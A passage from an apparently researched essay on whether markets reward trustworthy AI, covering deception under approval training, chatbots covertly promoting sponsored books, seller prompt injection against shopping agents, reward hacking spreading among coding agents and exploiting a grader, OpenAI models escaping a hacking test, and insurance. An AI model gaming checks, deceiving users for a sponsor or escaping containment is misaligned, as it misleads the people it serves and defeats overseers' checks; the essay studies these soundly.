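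El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in votes came with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with a 188.6% rise in disinformation. They conclude that competition for approval erodes alignment.

No one bought anything or voted in these simulations. A gain of 6.3% means that the audience preferred the trained model's pitch to the original model's 56.3% of the time, where equally good pitches would each win half the time. The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. The sales gain and the rise in deception come from different training methods, and the election figures come from two different models. The next table pairs each gain with the change in the same model, trained with text feedback in all three rows.

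| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Share with false claims, before and after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% to 6.41% | 26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% to 4.79% | 188.6% |

The percentage increases are large partly because the original models rarely made false claims. In sales, the rise is about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and original models had the same rate, 2.54%. The social media result is much more reliable, since false claims nearly tripled in all three checks.

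Deception and success did not always increase together. Training made Llama's social media posts more popular, but disinformation in them fell by up to 29%. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly more persuasive. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

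The comparison with untrained models does not separate the effect of approval from the effect of further training, which can change a model's behaviour whatever the audience prefers. A control model trained on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the change came from approval.

The simulated audience members read the messages but could not look anything up, return a product or warn other customers, so the detection probability in the trust premium formula is zero. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. They also tested whether the sales gain carries over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated result. But these people also had only the text to judge by.

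Kirk and colleagues tested simulated users more thoroughly, by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. The simulation ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as people did, but it was much worse at predicting individual preferences. After holding its own conversations, it named a participant's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Simulated audiences can indicate which way approval pushes a model on average when nobody checks its claims, but they are poor evidence of how much deception would persist in a market with returns, reviews and lawsuits.

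When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election content, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention.

### Advice with a hidden sponsor

A chatbot can satisfy its users while serving someone else's interests. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. They had randomly designated a fifth as sponsored. Some participants used a search page and others used a chatbot running one of five leading models from early 2026. The chatbot either listed sponsored books first or actively promoted them. In one version, participants received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and in another, the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing.

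Detection in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promotes them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
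| The same, with concealed promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with disclosure, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The labels told people which books had a sponsor, but the chatbot could still promote them. It often did so by describing other books briefly and flatly or adding warnings about them, and participants were more likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where it did this more.

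After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three versions with active promotion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it switched to the dollar.

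Participants were reconsidering a book, and many had probably ended up with one they liked, since the sponsored books were a random selection. This result therefore doesn't mean that most of them forgave the chatbot. A hidden sponsor would do more damage if the promoted product were worse, as a high-fee investment might be. Participants also couldn't switch to a neutral chatbot, the reaction that would reward an honest developer.

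A neutral chatbot could earn more than a sponsored one if a small share of customers switched to it. Suppose each has 1,000 customers and earns 10 per customer, and the sponsored one earns another 1 per customer from sponsors. The neutral chatbot earns more if about 5% of its rival's customers move to it. In the experiment, 22% of participants noticed some bias when the chatbot promoted books openly, and 15% did when it concealed the promotion. But judging from the study's other figures, about one in ten also suspected bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally. If everyone who suspected bias switched, the neutral chatbot would gain about 12% net against an open promoter but only 5% against a concealed one, just enough to make up for having no sponsors. If sponsors paid 5 per customer, the neutral chatbot would need to gain 20%.

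### AI agents as buyers

Software that reads every line of a listing might be a stricter selector than a person, and it may also become a more important one. Anthropic considers it plausible that dealings between AI agents will outnumber those involving people before anyone understands how to make them go well.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three AI models shop in a mock online store. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer versions have since replaced. Each page showed eight products, and the researchers randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. Unlike the book buyers, the models were less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", and the tag reduced a 10% chance of being chosen to between 8% and 9%. They were also very sensitive to ratings, and an extra tenth of a star raised the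 same 10% chance to between 15% and 20%. Bidders on eBay, by contrast, seemed to overlook complaints that they had to click to read.

Sellers with a good record could benefit from such buyers, provided the record is accurate. But an "Overall Pick" badge influenced the shoppers at least as much, raising a 10% chance of being chosen to between 20% and 43%. The researchers had assigned the badges at random, so a badge gave no information about the product. In a real shop, how far a badge could be trusted would depend on the platform that awards it.

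Position mattered too. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving from the bottom row to the top was worth about as much to a seller as being able to double the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Minor rewording could also win sales. When another AI system rewrote one product's description, under instructions not to invent features, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, although three quarters of the individual rewrites had no clear effect. Only one seller at a time did this, and some of the advantage might disappear if every seller did.

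In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market with AI agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for a restaurant or building contractor, asked questions and paid, while other agents answered for the businesses. With ideal search results, the best models bought almost as well as possible. But every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it in 60–100% of cases. Responding quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over responding later. A business whose agent took time to check that it could meet a request would lose most of its customers in this market, however much those customers valued accuracy.

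Some businesses also invented awards and customer reviews, spread false and alarming rumours about competitors, or used prompt injection (hiding commands to the customer's AI in ordinary text). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. Invented awards and reviews won extra business from weaker models, and prompt injection often diverted all of those models' payments to the dishonest seller. The customer's choice of agent therefore helps determine whether honest businesses can compete.

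All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lack some of these weaknesses and may also have new ones. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller that had adapted to the old preference would have lost sales even though its products hadn't changed.

### AI agents as colleagues

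AI agents increasingly build on each other's work, and an automatic check often determines which work is acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined what happens when such a check approves a cheat. *Reward hacking* means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task.

Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed. Under the rules, agents could not write code just to satisfy a test, and they had to stop and explain if a task was impossible. When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

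An accepted cheat shows agents how to cheat and suggests that cheating is allowed, and both seem to matter. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised their rate of cheating from 7% to 20%. Telling them only that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, with no example to copy, raised it to 44%.

Correcting the record afterwards helped less than one might hope:

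- A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.
- A warning from an honest colleague left cheating at 20% if the cheat had no label, and at 82% if the check had already accepted it.

Each accepted cheat here makes the next more likely (positive frequency dependence). Honest agents can add to the problem, because their correct code visibly fails. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. Yet when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Cheating was also less common after a fresh start. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation. When a new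 agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had started with an empty record.

Most of the experiments used a single model, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. But here, a customer who compared models by how much of their work passed the flawed check would have ranked last the model that always followed the rules.

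Agents in these experiments could not choose their colleagues or leave them, so they did not face the threat that deters cheating in Gauthier's and Frank's models. In most cases, Vaid also planted the first cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that agents in a Google DeepMind research project began cheating on their own. A hundred agents were working together on 71 open mathematical problems and had correctly solved 37 within an hour when one of them discovered a flaw in the automatic grader. A way to exploit it spread through their shared library, and 27 minutes later the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

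### Whether first impressions last

Someone who buys the "silicone" watch case will soon find out what it is made of, and can return it and leave a bad review. Companies that buy AI systems can hire specialists, run long trials and commission independent tests. Experiments that record a first reaction may therefore exaggerate how well imitations of trustworthiness do in a market.

None of the studies with human users tests repeated dealings. Cheng and colleagues asked about future use after one encounter, Salvi and colleagues observed one shopping session, and Kirk and colleagues' participants chatted for a few minutes on each topic. Jiang and colleagues' trust game comes closest. People in it learned to favour generous bots, but the results were fully disclosed. Salvi and colleagues expect that repeated use could either make users more sceptical or give the chatbot more trust to exploit.

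Experience should correct mistakes about watch cases better than mistakes about advice. Suppose a flattering chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel, so they don't apologise and they lose a friend. They never learn what an apology would have achieved, and may even return to the chatbot for comfort. Advice is therefore partly a credence good, meaning that buyers can't reliably judge its quality even after using it.

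General familiarity with AI seems to offer little protection. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked about as well on participants who knew more about AI or used it more as on other participants. The share of Kirk and colleagues' participants who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32% in the two years before the experiment, but participants still gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who read e-books every week. None of these studies tested professional buyers who had to justify a budget. When AI models acted as buyers, the more capable ones were better at ignoring invented awards but still took the first offer.

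Outside checks have been tested more directly, with mixed results. Vaid's reviewer and audit notes prevented some cheating, and Salvi and colleagues' labels doubled detection but barely changed what people chose. In both cases, the information appeared alongside the persuasive example or sales talk and had to compete with it. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would stop cheats from earning approval. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people might stop liking flattery if they recognized it as flattery, as they do with an insincere friend.

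Buyers could see published scores of how often each model cheats or flatters before they have a persuasive conversation with one. To test whether buyers would act on such scores, researchers could give people both an honest and a flattering assistant for several months, show them independent ratings of each, track how the advice turned out, and then charge them to keep one.

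## How AI customers have behaved

Many software developers buy access to AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of rival models through a single connection. A customer can switch models by changing one line of text. Customers pay by the *token*, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model handles. If customers pay extra for trustworthy models even when switching is easy, these figures should show some sign of it.

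### Quick to move, but not for a small discount

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed three model releases in early 2025 and found that customers took up each one quickly. Most of the rise in use came within a few weeks. Customers seldom relied on one supplier. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also made heavy use of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models.

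Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used OpenRouter data from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how fast customers switch models. A typical leading model lost half its share of revenue in the twelve weeks after its launch period, and about 96% within a year, although the model had not changed and its price rarely did. About four fifths of the lost share went to newer models from other companies. Spending on the platform grew so fast that the typical model's revenue in dollars fell by only 8%. Customers switched fastest in programming, where a leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks. Halving took about seven months in role-play, and there was no decline in translation.

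Customers have mostly chosen models for their capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, on an index built from many benchmarks, gets about fifteen times the use at the same price. A 10% price cut raises use by only about 7%.

These estimates suggest roughly how different kinds of value overhead would affect a developer with a small share of the market. If it raises its price by 10% and spends the whole increase on safety work, its use and profit both fall by 6% to 7%. If the safety work instead makes the model weaker by a tenth of a standard deviation, use falls by 24%, and the developer would have to cut its price by a third to win it back. A tenth of a standard deviation is about five weeks of progress at the pace at which the models in use were improving. A release three months late would start with about half the use it could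 have had.

By these estimates, customers would tolerate the 10% alignment tax that worried Leike if it came as a higher price, but would punish a much smaller loss of performance.

There are two reasons to think customers care more about price than this estimate suggests. First, Zhang and colleagues found no event that changed prices independently of quality, so if expensive models have advantages that the index misses, the estimate understates how many customers a higher price drives away. Second, the estimate implies that most sellers could increase revenue by charging more, and it would be odd for so many companies to overlook that.

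Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that customers were ten times less sensitive to price. A 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But they compared all models without adjusting for quality, and expensive models tend to be better, which hides part of the effect of price. The researchers, from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also suggest that customers accept higher prices when a model "has a trust advantage", but they didn't measure trust, and better performance would explain the same pattern.

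Falling prices also make a fixed safety cost a larger share of the price. According to Zhang and colleagues, the price of a given level of capability falls by about 70% a year, mainly because new models offer more for the money. At that rate, a safety cost that makes up 5% of the price today would make up about 17% a year later if it stayed the same. To keep that share from growing, safeguards have to get cheaper about as fast as models do.

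### Some loyalty, for reasons the data can't separate

Some customers keep using the same model. About 40% of people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among those who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these models were the first to solve a problem that mattered to their early users, who then built their systems around the models.

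Fradkin noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early 2025, although it cost more than twice as much per token and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% to 72.9%). When Claude 3.7 came out, it seemed to draw customers mainly from the previous Claude, not from rivals. Fradkin's suggested explanations include brand, better integration with coding tools, and qualities that benchmarks miss, or "vibes".

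Customers' trust in Anthropic could be one of those qualities. Zhang and colleagues' main estimates use a single adjustment for everything that distinguishes one developer from another, so it includes a reputation for honesty as well as good documentation and a persuasive sales team. The estimates account for a model's speed, its price and how much text it can take in at once, but not for how often it lies or cheats.

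### The turn to cheap open models

For most of 2025, OpenRouter's customers favoured closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reached about a third of traffic by the end of the year. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimated how the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fared after that.

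| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Four US labs' closed models, trillion tokens | Four labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four companies gained business throughout. Use of their closed models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, but use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold.

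Their share of the money probably fell much less than their share of tokens. Taboga cites research from mid-2025 in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, a company with 23% of the tokens would still collect about 70% of the spending if all the other tokens went to open models. Much of the growth may have been new work that was only worth doing at low prices. But some customers did leave. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

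Some users may also have come to open models to escape restrictions, because they see a refusal as a defect. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, role-play and storytelling made up more than half the use of open models, and the role-play category includes adult content.

The most informative episode about caution came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Moonshot acknowledged that when instructions were ambiguous, Kimi K3 could be too proactive and make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. An earlier Kimi model had disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. Within days of Kimi K3's release, demand was so high that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions. The warning may have put some buyers off, but not enough to leave the company with spare capacity.

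OpenRouter's customers are not typical, though. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers who care most about price and capability, because a marketplace attracts people who want to be able to switch. OpenRouter's data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and the hundreds of millions of people who use a developer's own app, such as ChatGPT. Programming and role-play are heavily over-represented. The 23% is therefore a poor guide to the four companies' share of the whole market. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, since they have to test each new one with their existing systems.

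There are signs of the same turn outside the marketplace. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Cursor, a popular coding tool, is among the apps Fradkin listed as missing from OpenRouter's figures. The chairmen consider the trend a security risk and were arguing for keeping the models out of federal contract work. Their three examples don't show how common the practice is. Still, Airbnb and DoorDash have valuable reputations, and the risk of being named in such a report did not outweigh the savings.

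### What companies say they need

Companies themselves put more weight on trust when they explain their choices. Taboga writes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need records of how a supplier handles their data, and a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. They get neither from a downloaded model file. Users cite such concerns among their reasons for staying with closed models. Chinese suppliers face the further objection that Chinese law requires them to cooperate with state intelligence.

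Investors seem to value such advantages. When Kimi K3 appeared, shares in two rival Chinese AI companies, Zhipu and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Futures tied to the expected stock market value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 2% and 5%. Taboga interprets this to mean that the American companies have customer relationships, computing capacity and contracts that a new model can't replace. The comparison is rough because other news moved markets on the same days, and the futures traded thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

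These buyers do want trustworthiness, but mostly the kind that protects them. A contract that promises confidentiality and compensation doesn't protect a stranger whom someone defrauds with the model's help, and it doesn't show whether the model is honest. A company can also meet part of its need without a trusted supplier by running an open-weight model on its own computers, which keeps its data in-house.

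Many companies have a reason to look at price first, whatever they say about trust. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in August, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and that share had not grown. McKinsey has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on adopting AI, though this result does little to promote adoption.

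### The customer that rejected a constraint

In most of this evidence, the effect of a company's values is hard to separate from the effect of its product's quality. But the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department was about values alone, because the department already had the product and wanted to keep it.

In 2024, the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

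Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline drawn from a later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on 26 February.

Hegseth and President Trump went much further than an ordinary customer, who would have taken its business elsewhere. They ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The ban covered business "even if unrelated to the military", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security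 under two laws. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude.

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a memorandum. He cited the refusal itself, Anthropic's ability to change how its models behave, and an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the incident to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, but Michael concluded that the company might one day disable its software.

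So the department took the constraint as a sign of unreliability. A hospital or a bank might be reassured that its supplier won't do certain things for any client, however important. An army that depends on the same supplier has to wonder what else the supplier might refuse, and when. Both are reasoning sensibly from the same trait about how the supplier is likely to treat them.

### What the refusal cost

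The contract that collapsed was worth $200 million, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. Replacing that sum with subscriptions at $20 a month would take about 830,000 people paying for a year, which is within reach for one of the world's most popular apps.

Anthropic says the designation cost it far more, billions of dollars in lost business, and damaged its reputation before a planned stock market listing. The company was seeking relief in court at the time, so it had reason to stress its losses. In April, the appeals court in Washington saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

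If Anthropic's figure is right, the contract was at most a tenth of the loss, and the rest came from the department's power over other customers. A company that builds aircraft parts might have accepted, or even liked, Claude's two prohibitions and would still have had to drop Claude to keep its military orders. The break-even rule assumes that each customer decides for itself. If one customer can decide for thousands of others, a constraint can be ruinous even when most of them would accept it.

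### Two courts, two answers

Two courts then considered the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the wider bans, as "illegal and baseless". She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand, according to MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026). But MeriTalk reported that she left the department free to choose a different supplier by lawful means, so a seller protected from punishment for unpopular values can still lose the sale.

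On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the law as covering any supplier that could manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic pointed out that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

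Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If several suppliers had insisted on the same two prohibitions, the department might have had to accept them for lack of an alternative. But the threat of the label makes it dangerous to be the second supplier to insist, so a constraint is less likely to spread. OpenAI had in any case announced its own deal within hours of the break.

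According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the department's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had shifted away from Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case. On 20 November, before the court had decided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

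### Whether other customers rewarded it

The dispute probably caused Claude's rise to the top of Apple's download charts, since the product did not suddenly improve. But it is unclear why people downloaded it. Some must have admired the refusal. Others had probably never heard of Claude before the news coverage, and would have tried it after any story that big.

People can also download Claude's free app and keep using ChatGPT, just as the coding customers Fradkin studied used several models at once. So a new Claude user is not necessarily a lost customer for OpenAI. An app's chart position also doesn't measure payments or how long people stay. If the newcomers were as loyal as the most loyal groups on OpenRouter, about 40% would still have been active in the fifth month. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about two million new subscribers to keep the 830,000 that would make up for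 the contract.

Any growth in business customers is even harder to credit to the refusal. Anthropic was already strong among programmers a year before the dispute, at higher prices than Google's, and companies that buy Claude for its coding would have kept coming even if the Pentagon had never objected. OpenRouter's totals can't show whether the refusal won customers, because Taboga's table combines Anthropic with three competitors, and the total would look the same if customers had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic out of principle.

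Switching AI suppliers is difficult, so quick reactions are misleading in both directions. The Defense Department had a direct order and a replacement supplier, but it still missed its 180-day deadline of 2 September. A company that admired Anthropic's stand might likewise need many months to move its systems to Claude. Comparing contract renewals at Anthropic and OpenAI over the following year, among companies with similar needs, would be better evidence than download charts.

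The visible refusal seems to have softened the loss of one large customer by bringing Anthropic attention and some goodwill. The evidence doesn't show that it brought enough lasting revenue to cover even the contract, let alone the billions.

### The pledge that Anthropic loosened

In the same week in February 2026, Anthropic weakened a different commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it had promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The third version narrowed the conditions for such a delay. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, which might leave the world less safe. It also said that it couldn't build some future safeguards alone.

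Critics such as Max Tegmark saw Anthropic giving in to its incentives. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic changed its promise as that point came closer. In its defence, Anthropic announced the change openly rather than keep the old wording and break the promise later. The new policy also commits the company to regular public reports on the risks of its models, which give outsiders something to check.

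Anthropic risked a $200 million contract over one principle while retreating from another, on pausing. A pause would have cost it far more than the contract. By the estimate from OpenRouter's data, falling three months behind would roughly halve a model's use, and no group of customers would be likely to make up for that. Most of the benefits of a pause would also go to people who buy nothing from Anthropic.

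Few customers can have noticed the revised pledge, and Claude still reached the top of the download charts a few days later. The refusal was a simple story with a famous opponent and a deadline, while the pledge concerned a pause that might never have happened.

### What buyers can find out

Customers who want an honest model now have better information than they did a year ago. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks, covering 25 test scenarios.

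| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to matter to any company that lets an agent work unsupervised, though the rates on everyday tasks may be quite different from those in safety tests. Customers also can't learn much about a model from its brand. The third and last models in the table both come from Google, so a customer who trusted the name could end up with either. Someone who relied on Anthropic's reputation for safety would have chosen a model that cheats about five times as often as OpenAI's.

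Choosing a model by price alone may be the riskiest approach. Google's Flash models are its fast, inexpensive line, and the current one had the highest rate of cheating among the five models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable models on the market, had the lowest, so a buyer who cared only about capability would also have got the model that cheated least. If that pattern held across many models, honesty would be an alignment windfall, but five models are too few to tell whether it does.

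A tracker like this can't show whether a model would do something catastrophic in a rare situation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined that question in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

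METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had read everything Anthropic published would therefore have viewed its monitoring too favourably, and customers are unlikely to detect flaws of this kind.

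The review shows one advantage of openness, since METR could criticise the report only because Anthropic wrote it and let outsiders examine it. But openness can also put a company at a disadvantage, because a competitor that publishes no such report avoids this kind of review, and a hurried buyer may then assume that the competitor's record is clean.

No documented shift in sales has followed either publication. Gray Swan's tracker is only days old, and METR's review has been out for less than seven weeks. Even an actual effect would be hard to see on OpenRouter, where a leading model loses half its share every few months however it behaves. The clearest sign would be customers leaving Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.7 for models of similar price and ability that cheat less.

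## What insurers reward and refuse to cover

Few customers can judge how likely an AI system is to cause a rare and expensive accident. Insurers have a stronger reason to try, because they set a price in advance and then pay for the accidents of everyone they cover. If an insurer can recognise a safer system and charge less to cover it, customers will see the lower price even if they can't judge the system's safety themselves.

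### How a premium can pay for safety

An insurance premium is roughly the expected loss (the chance of a loss multiplied by its size) plus a *loading*, which covers the insurer's running costs, capital and profit. Suppose a company uses an AI system with a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000. The expected loss is 20,000, and with a loading of 30% the premium is 26,000. The premium for a system with a 0.5% chance of the same loss is 6,500. The safer system saves the company 19,500 a year in premiums, so it is worth buying even if it costs up to that much more per year.

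An uninsured company that could afford the loss would also gain an average of 15,000 a year from the safer system. But accidents are so rare that it might never notice the gain, while an insured company sees the saving on every bill.

An insurer can reward safer systems only if it has data on past losses and can tell which systems are safer. The losses must also not all happen at once, and the insured must be liable for them.

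Claims data accumulate slowly. If an insurer covered 100 systems of each kind for a year, it would expect two claims from the riskier group and one or none from the safer group. More than a quarter of the time, the safer group would have at least as many claims by chance. By the time the difference was clear, customers would have replaced the systems. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months. They suggest setting prices from test scores instead of the missing claims history. An insurer could start with results like Gray Swan's cheating rates, but it would have to find out whether cheating in tests predicts claims.

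An insurer that can't tell careful systems from careless ones has Akerlof's problem in reverse, because the buyers know more than the seller. If half the systems are careful, it has to charge everyone 16,250, more than three times a careful system's expected loss. Some careful companies then go without cover, which raises the average risk of the rest and pushes the premium towards 26,000. Insurers call this *adverse selection*. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates that a flat price makes customers who use agents to process documents subsidise those who use them for financial operations by $17,000–20,000 per episode, until the low-risk customers leave.

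An audit can separate the two groups, but its mistakes weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose it passes every careful system and also three in ten careless ones. Companies whose systems pass now pay 11,000, and those whose systems fail pay 26,000. A careless company pays 21,500 on average, so becoming careful saves it 10,500, a little more than half of what it would save if the audit were perfect.

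Liability matters because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the company in the example owed its victims only 5% of the loss, the safer system would save it 975 a year instead of 19,500. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection to a Californian working group that had suggested insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

AI developers limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap it at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS. A customer who pays $50,000 a year and loses $1,000,000 can therefore recover at most 5% of the loss. Developers exempt copyright and similar claims from these limits. CSIS found that even large companies accept such terms because they have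 so few developers to choose from.

The remaining risk falls on the companies that use the models, whose insurers could in principle reward them for choosing models carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that if it were clear who bears AI losses, business customers would have a financial reason to prefer audited models, and developers would have a reason to seek audits.

Victims who aren't customers of an AI company have no contract with it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and that OpenAI had not agreed.

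### Cover that insurers are withdrawing

Many companies' liability policies never mention AI, so they may cover AI accidents even though nobody priced that risk. Insurers call this *silent AI*, and Trout and colleagues believe it accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. A company with silent cover pays the same premium however safe its AI system is, and its insurer pays for the accidents, so the company gains little by making the system safer.

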